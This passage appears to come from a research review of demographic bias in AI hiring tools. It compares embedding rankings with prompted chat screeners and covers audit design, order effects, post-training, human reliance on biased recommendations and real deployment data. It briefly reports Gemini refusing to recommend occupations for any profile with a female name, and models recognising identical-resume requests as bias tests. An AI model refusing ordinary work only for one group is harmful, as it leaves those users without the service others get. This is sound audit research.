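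In the preregistration, which has the same title, Elass (2024) planned to tell the model that the applicant was a woman, that the applicant was a man, or nothing about gender. Comparing all three conditions can show whether a gap comes from lower scores for women or higher scores for men, which comparing only women with men can't. An employer trying to fix the system may need to know which is the case.

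The study's experiments were in English, used the US labour market as their reference, and followed no real applicants. The study gives good reason to doubt that language models in general are free of occupational bias, but it covers only gender, so it provides no evidence about whether racial gaps follow the makeup of the workforce.

### Why the two kinds of model may disagree

Studies had found occupational stereotypes in generative models before 2026. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found that when GPT wrote resumes, women's resumes listed occupations with less experience, and Asian and Hispanic resumes contained signs of immigration, such as education outside the United States. Wilson and Caliskan acknowledge that their conclusion contrasts with 2023 work by Kotek, Dockum and Sun that found occupational bias in language models. They also cite tests by Bloomberg reporters in which GPT models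 ranked Hispanic women first for human resources jobs twice as often as men. Retail was the only career in which the reporters found no disadvantaged group.

The difference between embedding and generative models might be real. Contrastive training teaches an embedding model to match a resume to a relevant job, and a detailed work history is usually enough for this without the name. A generative model has to judge the applicant, and its judgement may draw on wider associations, including ideas about who usually does the work. This explanation is speculative, because nobody seems to have run both kinds of model on the same resumes in enough occupations.

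Much of the disagreement could instead come from differences between the experiments. Stating that an applicant is a woman sends a stronger signal than putting "Sarah Williams" above a thousand tokens of work history. When the Bocconi study signalled gender with names, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them. If changing the signal can reverse one model's result, we should expect some disagreement between audits that use names and audits that use explicit labels.

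The Bocconi researchers also measured the size of the gap in each range of occupations, whereas Wilson and Caliskan based their argument on which group won each test. If a model has a strong general preference and a moderate slope, looking only at which group won could easily show White or male names ahead in almost every test and fail to reveal the slope.

Candidate order adds noise to prompted comparisons but not to embeddings. In *Fragile preferences*, when GPT-4o-mini compared a man and a woman, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in the position it favoured 92.8% of the time. If an evaluator didn't balance the order within every occupation, a difference of a few points between occupations could be due entirely to how often the woman came first.

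### Ranking jobs for a candidate

All of the rankings so far start with a job and sort the candidates, but a job site also starts with a candidate and sorts the jobs. If the order changes with the candidate's name, the site is steering people of different groups toward different work. This steering can harm candidates before they apply, because they may never see the advertisement for a job they could have got.

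The two rankings detect different kinds of bias. Suppose a resume suits both an engineering job and a human resources job:

| Version of the resume | Engineering score | Human resources score | Top job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 0.80 | 0.79 | Engineering |
| Woman's name, general preference for men | 0.78 | 0.77 | Engineering |
| Woman's name, occupational bias | 0.79 | 0.80 | Human resources |

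The general preference lowers both of the woman's scores by 0.02. It would hurt her against male candidates for either job, but it doesn't change the order of her jobs. Occupational bias lowers one score and raises the other, so it changes which job comes first. A ranking of jobs therefore detects only the part of the bias that depends on the job, not a general preference.

Steering is a convenient second test of the "no occupational biases" claim. An evaluator could take the ten highest-ranked jobs for each version of a resume and average the share of women in those occupations. If the average were 48% under women's names and 41% under men's, the model would be steering women toward occupations where the share of women is 7 percentage points higher. Some job descriptions score well with almost every resume, perhaps because of their length or phrasing, but this affects both versions equally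 and mostly cancels out.

Wilson and Caliskan's published scores can't be used for this test, because each named resume was scored only against jobs in its own occupation. Scoring every resume against every job would involve 554 × 571 = 316,334 pairs for each name instead of 39,814. This would add little computation to the original audit, since the extra pairs need only cosine calculations and no new embeddings.

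Research on steering has mostly used generative models. Salinas and Shah (2023), summarising their work with three colleagues, report that ChatGPT and LLaMA consistently recommended low-paying jobs to Mexican workers and suggested secretarial roles to women. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 suggest jobs for 24 profiles balanced between men and women. They found no significant gender difference in the job titles, although the model described women as more empathetic and men as more strategic. The similar job titles are weak evidence of progress since 2023, because 24 profiles are too few to detect anything except very strong steering.

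### A design that could settle the question

An audit meant to distinguish occupational bias from a general preference needs far more than nine occupations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation between the gap and the workforce share, it needs about 29 occupations if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. Audits of this size are practical. The Bocconi study covered 98 occupations, and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations.

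How widely the occupations vary in their share of women matters as much as how many there are. If σ is 4 points, the nine occupations in the 2024 audit would give a 95% interval of about ±0.19 around the estimated gender slope, so even model B's slope of 0.2 would barely be detectable. Sixty occupations spread evenly from 5% to 95% women would narrow the interval to about ±0.04.

The evaluator should also choose occupations so that workforce share is not correlated with pay or seniority. At each level of female employment, the list should include both well-paid and badly paid jobs. An audit of race should use a separate list chosen to cover a wide range of Black workforce shares, because a list that varies widely in female share may vary little in Black share.

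The same names should appear in every occupation, and each base resume should appear with every name. Otherwise, a difference between occupations might come from the names. The resumes are harder to keep constant, since an accountant's resume wouldn't suit a nursing job, but related occupations can share some of them. An office manager who did bookkeeping could plausibly apply for jobs in accounting, human resources or sales, and scoring that resume against all three shows whether the name effect changes when only the job does. For the remaining resumes, the evaluator can keep the length similar, because a name has less effect in a longer resume.

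There is a case for letting qualifications vary between groups, as they do among real applicants. In *PopResume*, Yu and colleagues based their resumes on US population statistics and split the gap between groups into parts:

total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and proxies are the applicant's name and home state. An advantage of 3 points through qualifications and a disadvantage of 3 points through proxies would add up to no gap, much as opposite gaps in different occupations can cancel. Yu and colleagues found five patterns of discrimination that overall measures missed. Their method addresses a different question, though. If the gap in qualifications varies between occupations, the total gap will vary too, even if the model treats names identically everywhere. To isolate the model's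 response to a name, the evaluator has to hold qualifications fixed. *PopResume* also covers only five occupations, which is too few to estimate a slope.

For the analysis, the natural choice is a multilevel model, a regression that allows for the fact that measurements come in groups. The outcome y is the difference in score between two versions of the same resume for the same job:

y = α + β(share − average share) + u + v + w + z + b(share − average share) + ε

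The first two terms are the average gap, α, and the slope, β. The next four allow for differences between occupations (u), jobs (v), resumes (w) and pairs of names (z), and ε is the remaining noise. The term b lets the slope differ between pairs of names. Without b, one pair that happened to suit engineering and another that suited teaching could look like a slope for the whole group, and adding more resumes would make this mistaken result seem more certain.

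A multilevel model also prevents small samples from producing dramatic results for particular occupations. It shrinks each occupation's estimated remainder according to how noisy it is:

adjusted remainder = raw remainder × σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + standard error²)

Here σᵤ is the typical size of the real remainders. If σᵤ is 2 points and an occupation's raw remainder is 6 points with a standard error of 4, its adjusted remainder is 6 × 2² / (2² + 4²) = 1.2 points. An occupation with 22 resumes would need very strong evidence to stand out.

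The evaluator should run the analysis on selection rates as well as scores. The selection-rate analysis needs the same number of base resumes for every occupation, and each resume should get one random name in each simulated ranking. Otherwise, the cutoff alone could create differences between occupations.

If α is clearly different from zero and both β and σᵤ are close to zero, the results would support Wilson and Caliskan's interpretation. If β is clearly different from zero, the bias varies with the makeup of each occupation's workforce, whatever the value of α. If σᵤ is large but β is close to zero, that would mean the bias depends on the occupation for some other reason, which the evaluator could investigate by adding pay or seniority to the model.

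Showing that a model has no occupational bias takes more data than showing that it has some. The evaluator first has to decide which slopes are too small to matter. If a difference of less than 2 points between occupations with 10% and 90% women is acceptable, the whole 95% interval for the slope has to fit between −0.025 and 0.025. If σ is 4 points and the occupations are spread evenly, this takes about 150 occupations even when the estimated slope is zero.

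## Comparing the result with models that are asked to judge candidates

In the 2024 audit, embeddings usually favoured White names. Most prompted screeners tested since then either treat Black and White names alike or slightly favour Black names. The two kinds of model differ less on gender, where both the corrected embedding results and most prompted screeners favour women. An employer therefore can't assume that a quick, cheap embedding audit shows how a chatbot would treat the same applicants.

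Researchers had similar doubts about older systems. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a common measure of bias in word embeddings with group differences in the performance of programs built on them, and found no correlation. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews later work on language models and describes the evidence as mixed. A ranking audit is closer to a real decision than those older measures because it counts which candidates clear a cutoff, but it still relies on similarity scores rather than a model's answers to questions.

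### What a prompted screener does differently

An embedding model scores each resume separately, but a model prompted to screen candidates may read one candidate, a pair or a whole list at once. When it reads several, each candidate's result can depend on the other candidates and their order.

A prompted screener's results also depend on the instructions it gets about how to judge. Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates from the same complete resumes under different instructions. When they told GPT-4o-mini, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, to use the entire profile, it estimated $899 more for the male versions. When they told it to use only the name, the gap rose to $1,774. The gap widened in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, although the name-only instruction may itself cause the model to rely on the name.

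Embedding models always return a number, whereas chat models can refuse to answer. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes another team's audit in which Gemini refused to recommend occupations for any profile with a female name. Evaluators often drop refusals from the analysis, which can hide a gap between groups. If a model refuses to evaluate 10% of the women but accepts half of the remaining women and half of the men, its acceptance rates are 45% for women and 50% for men. Dropping the refusals makes both rates 50%.

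The models' training differs too. After a chat model learns to predict text, its developers post-train it on examples and ratings of good answers. Some of these examples concern the treatment of particular groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports that 5.8% of examples in the safety portion of the data for Olmo 3, an open model, mention gender and 5.1% mention race.

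### Fourteen models answering yes or no

Gao and colleagues ran the largest name audit of prompted screeners. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. For the gender comparison, the researchers made male and female versions for each race, which gave 48,048 pairs. A model's yes or no output determined whether each applicant got a phone screen.

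In the table, a positive race gap means the model answered yes more often for White names, and a positive gender gap means it answered yes more often for men. The yes rate comes from the race comparison. An asterisk marks a gap significant at the 5% level before any correction for the number of models.

| Model | Release | Yes rate | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
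| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
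| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured White names or men. Nine of the other thirteen models favoured Black names, and seven of those gaps remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other four had no significant gap. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender comparison favoured women.

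Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training between 2023 and 2024 reversed the bias. This is plausible, but only one of the models is from 2023. They also argue that one mechanism may have caused both reversals, because models that favour Black names also tend to favour women. However, the correlation between the published race and gender gaps is only 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the later models, those that favour Black names more do not tend to favour women more.

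The apparent size of GPT-3.5-turbo's gap depends on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues note that 2.12 percentage points is more than the 1.6 points they give for large US employers. But the model approved 91% of applicants, so White names got only about 2.4% more callbacks in relative terms, compared with 9% in the field experiment. In the same set of answers, the model rejected about 10.1% of Black names and 7.9% of White ones, so Black names were rejected 27% more often.

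### What a yes or no leaves out

Most pairs in a yes-or-no audit get the same answer twice, which can hide weak preferences. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 547 pairs (2.3%), and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3,643 (15.2%).

Yes-or-no answers can hide even large differences in qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested versions of a software engineer's resume on the model MiniMax-M3. The model gave the original an average score of 72.0 out of 100, compared with 59.5 after they removed three required qualifications and 81.2 after they added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time.

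How readily a model answers yes can also change for unclear reasons. GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of applicants in Gao and colleagues' race comparison and 45% in their gender comparison, although the prompt was the same. They don't explain the change, which is far larger than either of the model's demographic gaps. The models also had little information about the job, because the prompt gave the company, job title, location and date rather than a full job description.

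Gao and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models do before they answer, but an employer might leave it on. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reran part of their audit on two models with reasoning enabled. A small advantage for Black names in the ratings shrank from 0.075 to 0.009. The second estimate has a 95% interval from −0.071 to 0.088, which includes the original 0.075, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning narrows the gap.

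### Pairs with a known better candidate

A name audit can't show whether a screener screens well. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) test this alongside bias, using two ideas from psychological measurement: criterion validity, which requires that relevant qualifications affect the decision, and discriminant validity, which requires that irrelevant details, such as race or an unrelated hobby, do not.

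To test both, they need pairs in which the right answer is beyond dispute. They count one candidate as better only if that person has every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more. Two candidates with the same relevant qualifications are equal. The measures are then

criterion validity = pairs in which the model picks the better candidate / unequal pairs

discriminant validity = pairs in which the model declines to choose / equal pairs

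Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job advertisements and sorted the qualifications in each into required and preferred. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote base resumes that met exactly the required qualifications. Removing one, two or three required qualifications made a weaker candidate, and adding one, two or three preferred ones made a stronger candidate. To make equally qualified pairs, the researchers had the resume reworded and gave the two copies different names, or awards and memberships that signalled race and gender.

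In the table, the first figure in each pair is for resumes that Claude wrote and the second for resumes that Gemini wrote. A coin toss would score 0.50 on criterion validity. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Criterion validity, three apart | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95 |
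| GPT-5 | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.81 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.86, 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.88 | 0.96 |

Llama 3.3 70B does very well in the last column but worst in the first. It usually declined to choose, which is correct only when the candidates are equal, and 94% of its errors came from declining to choose between unequal candidates. Webster calls a similar problem the "illusion of neutrality". In his audit of eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A name audit can miss this problem because a screener that accepts every candidate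 will pass it.

Castleman and colleagues also made the models choose between equal candidates. An unbiased model would select each group about half the time, but the models generally selected White men least often. The gaps varied by job, and they shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales job. GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not, even though it was the best at finding the stronger candidate, so accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment. When models could decline to choose and the resumes indicated each candidate's group through awards or memberships, they still chose White men over an equal candidate 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

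The forced choice matches an embedding ranking more closely, since exact ties almost never happen in an embedding ranking. Its result is the opposite of the 2024 result, in which White men's names were favored over Black men's in every test.

### Ties, order and wording

Vohra and Ravikiran asked five recent models to rank four applications at a time, with ties allowed. When the applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models tied all four every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Identical resumes reveal almost nothing about these models' preferences, although they are very informative with embeddings.

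The researchers avoided this problem by mixing resumes of four quality levels and rotating the names, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level and in each position. The models never ranked these resumes as tied, and they described only 2% of the requests as bias tests. In hiring, the average difference between Black and White names was 0.008 places (95% interval −0.044 to 0.060). Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The names came from Elder and Hayes's database, which was also the source of the names in the 2024 embedding audit.

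The first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places. In standardised units, this is about twice the largest demographic difference (0.094 against 0.049), but the uncertainty is too large to be sure that order matters more than demographics. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the other direction. All four of their models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger resume came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest resume did best in last place.

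The direction of the order effect differs between audits, so no standard correction for it will work. Roy and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each list. Chen and Xiao presented every pair in both orders, with instructions that forbade ties, encouraged them or were neutral.

Averaging over both orders prevents a false gap, but a strong order effect can still shrink a real one. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the White name are b + o when it comes second and b − o when it comes first, where b is the preference for White names and o is the effect of order. If b = 0.2 and o = 0, the model chooses the White name 55% of the time. If b stays the same but o = 3, the model chooses the White name 96.1% of the time in one order and 5.7% in the other. The average is 50.9%, which is only 0.9 percentage points above an even split, compared with 5 points when order has no effect.

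Vohra and Ravikiran's test of wording mainly shows how a flaw in study design can look like racial bias. Under one rephrased instruction, Black names seemed to score 0.42 points lower than White names on a five-point scale. This happened because the way the researchers assigned names in this test put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording almost disappeared.

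### Groups outside the United States

Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but individual cases could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave a resume 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, but after the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. These examples are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias, because other cases went the opposite way and a search through thousands of scores will always find some pairs with large gaps.

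*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on resumes for a Japanese setting. Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average than identical candidates with male names, with a 95% interval from 0.121 to 0.203. GPT-4o had the largest gap, and Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap.

Keita and colleagues included Arab and Native American applicants in their salary audit, which used US resumes. When the models were given the ordinary recruiter role and full profiles, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The full profiles also differed in affiliations and sometimes languages, so the gaps can't be attributed to names alone.

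### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Post-training may have changed models' decisions without removing the underlying associations, which could explain the contrast with embeddings. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model still favoured popular and stereotypically White names in artificial tasks that required it to choose a name. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models ranked groups for expertise in mostly the same order before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

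Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that post-training affects hiring decisions. In ten pairs of models, they compared a base model, which has had no post-training, with its post-trained version. Post-training increased the advantage of women and Black candidates about fivefold. Across all 20 post-trained models they studied, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than White ones.

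But two of their findings fit this explanation badly. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so post-training had no preference for White candidates to reverse. Post-training also changed the models internally. In the larger Olmo 3 model, it increased how strongly a female or Black label pushed towards selection, mostly in the later stages of processing. The effect of post-training on decisions was also fairly uniform across 177 occupations, apart from an advantage for women that grew with pay, which is closer to a general preference than to the occupational pattern in the Bocconi study.

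Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race and gender outright. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used names instead, tested ten other pairs of models, and found a much smaller change. Post-training raised callbacks for Black and female candidates by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. Without two of the models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average racial change was close to zero. Gemma 3's gap against Black names fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Post-training may well have removed a bias against Black names in some models, but it didn't do so generally.

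The other explanation is that the studies measured different things. The 2024 racial result reversed when the White names were rarer, and it was a count of significant tests, regardless of how small the gaps were. Gao and colleagues' results would look just as dramatic if reported as a count. Nine of the 14 models (64%) significantly favoured Black names, but the median gap among those nine was 0.70 points.

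Results from prompted screeners also vary with the question. In the callback audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered yes for women 2.12 percentage points more often than for men. In Keita and colleagues' audit, a DeepSeek model (possibly a different version) in the ordinary recruiter role estimated salaries 1.47% higher for men when only the name, title and pronouns changed. Because results vary this much among prompted tasks, a difference between prompted models and embeddings doesn't yet need a special explanation. The agreement on gender supports the same conclusion, since the embedding models favoured women's names without the post-training that supposedly produced this preference in chat models.

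### The same names and resumes in both kinds of model

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to run the same named resumes through both kinds of model, which no published audit appears to have done. Seshadri and colleagues came closest. They tested a pipeline in which an embedding model finds resumes and a generative model summarises them, but they measured exclusion from the shortlist in the first step and differences between summaries in the second, so the results can't be compared directly. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* leaves open whether a more capable evaluator model would change the amount of bias an audit detects.

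The 2024 materials would suit such a comparison. GritLM-7B, one of the three models in that audit, can both produce embeddings and generate text. The evaluator could also test the Mistral-7B base model and its chat version. Instead of recording only yes or no, the evaluator would read the probability that each generative model assigns to "yes", which gives every version a graded score. All the scores could then go through the same pools, cutoffs and measures. These are some possible results:

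| Embeddings favour | Base model favours | Chat model favours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | White names | Neither group | Post-training removed the preference |
| White names | Neither group | Neither group | Measuring similarity differs from judging candidates |
| White names | White names | White names | Earlier studies differed in names, pools or measures |

The second row would need a check on criterion validity. Base models barely responded to qualifications in Wang and colleagues' study, so a base model might favour neither group because it wasn't evaluating the candidates.

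A full rerun would take about 3.2 million questions per generative model, but a 1% sample would give 400 answers for each of the 80 names. The evaluator could calculate each name's average effect in both kinds of model and correlate the two sets of effects within each racial and gender group. A high correlation would mean that mostly the same names help or hurt an applicant in both, even if the overall gaps differ.

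Noise would weaken this correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first set × reliability of second set)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between name effects measured on one set of jobs and the same effects measured on another. If reliability is 0.9 for embeddings and 0.4 for the chat model, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two models' name effects would appear as only 0.48. The evaluator should therefore estimate both reliabilities before concluding that embeddings fail to predict what a prompted screener does.

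## From a simulated ranking to hiring in practice

An employer's screening software usually does more than compare embeddings. It may discard applications that lack certain keywords, rewrite resumes in a standard form, or pass the best matches to another model. A recruiter then reads some of the results. Each of these steps can weaken or strengthen a bias in the embeddings.

### Filters, extraction and reordering

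A keyword filter that looks for "payroll" treats a resume the same regardless of the name on it. But the resumes that pass still carry names, so the filter doesn't remove a name effect from the ranking that follows, and it can enlarge that effect on who gets interviewed. Suppose a White name adds 0.003 to a resume's score, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the employer interviews the top 10% of a pool split evenly between White and Black names. Then 10.9% of the resumes with White names and 9.1% of those with Black names get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.84. If a filter leaves only candidates with similar experience and the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the rates become 12.6% and 7.4%, and the ratio drops to 0.59.

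A filter can also introduce bias through wording. For *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2025), Fabris, Rus and colleagues wrote 200 candidate profiles for ten jobs in Western Europe. Some described recent migrants, who used less common terms for the same experience, such as "line operator" for "factory operative". Raters who couldn't see names, employers or schools gave these profiles 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.28 for non-European candidates who had lived in Europe all their adult lives. The researchers had designed the two groups to be equally qualified. Human readers may mark down a synonym, but a filter that needs an exact match will miss it completely. A name audit can't detect this bias, because every version of a resume uses the same words.

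Structured extraction, the step in the ManpowerGroup audit that reduces each resume to fields such as role and skills, is more likely to remove a name effect. But the extracting model still reads the whole resume, so it could write "led a team" for one applicant and "supported a team" for another with the same history. An evaluator can test for this by running the extraction on copies of a resume under different names and comparing the extracted texts. If the texts are identical, the name can't affect the ranking. If they differ, the evaluator has to repeat the extraction for each copy to distinguish a name effect from chance, because Yashwant and colleagues use a setting that allows slight random variation. Demographic clues that count as qualifications, such as fluency in Arabic, may survive extraction.

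Many systems then use a second model to reorder the shortlist, as most of the TalentCLEF teams did. This model can't bring back anyone the embeddings left out, so the steps multiply:

overall impact ratio = ratio at the first step × ratio among those who passed it

Both ratios must have the same group's selection rate in the numerator. Suppose the embedding model passes 12% of resumes with White names and 8% of those with Black names, a Black-to-White ratio of 0.67. If the second model selects half of the remaining resumes in each group, the final rates are 6% and 4%, and the ratio stays at 0.67. If it selects 50% of the remaining resumes with White names and 60% of those with Black names, the ratio rises to 0.80. If those two percentages are swapped, the ratio falls to 0.56.

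Some correction is plausible even if the second model ignores names. When resumes with Black names have to be slightly better to pass the first step, those that pass are stronger on average, and a model that judged only qualifications would select more of them. Some companies also reorder results to balance groups. Fabris and colleagues cite a 2019 test on LinkedIn's recruitment platform in which reordering improved fairness measures without hurting business measures.

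### Recruiters and the order of the list

Fabris and colleagues measured how much the order of a list affects who is chosen. They recruited 142 people in Europe online and had them choose one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. Some lists were in order of fitness for the job. In others, the next candidate usually came from the European group, or usually from the non-European group, with each group kept in order of fitness.

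The table shows how much less likely non-European candidates were to be selected than European candidates. The last two columns split the experiments into those where people mostly chose from the top of the list and those where they looked further down.

| Order of the list | All experiments | Choices near the top | Choices further down |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fitness | 12% | 19% | – |
| Favouring European candidates | 22% | 41% | 4% |
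| Favouring non-European candidates | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Reliance on rank therefore enlarged the bias in the list. The effect wasn't symmetrical, because an order that favoured non-European candidates brought them only to parity. When the list was ordered by fitness, the two groups had almost equal visibility, but European candidates still did better. An exposure ratio of 1 in a simulated audit would not guarantee that the people who read the list would treat both groups equally.

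The comparison between the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fabris and colleagues sorted the experiments by where people's choices fell, and people may have chosen candidates near the top for their better qualifications. Participants chose from the bottom half of the list 18% of the time when candidates varied widely in fitness and 31% when they were similar. Showing full profiles, instead of making people click for details, also raised the share of choices from the bottom half from 22% to 27%.

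*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) used a larger group, 1,079 online workers acting as employers. Fabris and colleagues say its findings confirm that fairer rankings can help minority candidates. Neither experiment used professional recruiters, who tend to look further down a list than ordinary search engine users.

### Reviewers and biased recommendations

Employers often describe human review as a safeguard against a biased model. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States and simulated AI recommendations. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

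The "moderate" bias in the recommendations came from a ranking like the one in the 2024 audit. The researchers used the same three embedding models and calculated each group's share of the top 10%, but they signalled race more strongly than in the audit by adding student and ethnic organisations to the resumes. They invented the "severe" bias, which always favoured the same group. The researchers had 1,526 decisions after excluding trials in which people chose the unqualified candidate or that were affected by an error in the recommendations.

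| Recommendations | Two White candidates chosen, high-status jobs | Two White candidates chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices closely matched them, with no significant difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. For high-status jobs, their chance of choosing two White candidates fell by 44.6 points when the recommendations severely favoured the other group. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand shifted some choices by about 13 points, but no individual comparison was significant.

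The 90% figure is the share of valid choices in which White candidates got two of the three places, not their share of all places. In the other 10%, they got one place, so they averaged 1.9 places and the other group averaged 1.1. Each group had two candidates, so the selection rates were 95% and 55%, a ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71.

Professionals followed AI advice much less in a European experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. About a third received no AI advice, a third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender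 and nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Even when the model gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were equally likely to follow the generic model and the fair model. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the gender gap, as participants without AI favoured women and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the gap between nationalities.

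Several differences could explain why reliance was so much lower than in the American experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues used professionals, paid them for good choices and warned them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. Wilson and colleagues used members of the public and concealed the purpose of the study. An auditor can't assume that reviewers will copy a model's bias exactly, but reviewers didn't cancel it in either experiment.

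### Four million real applications

The best evidence on deployed hiring algorithms comes from Bommasani and colleagues, whose data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applications went through one vendor, pymetrics, which used online games instead of screening resumes. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant as "recommend" or "do not recommend".

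In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%). They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Without the correction, they would have counted 136 positions.

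Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of Black candidates' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, misstates the 26% as the share of applicants. For Asian applicants, adverse impact appeared in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of their applications. If these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have passed.

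Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem too. These are the results for Black applicants in the named occupational groups:

| Occupational group | Impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
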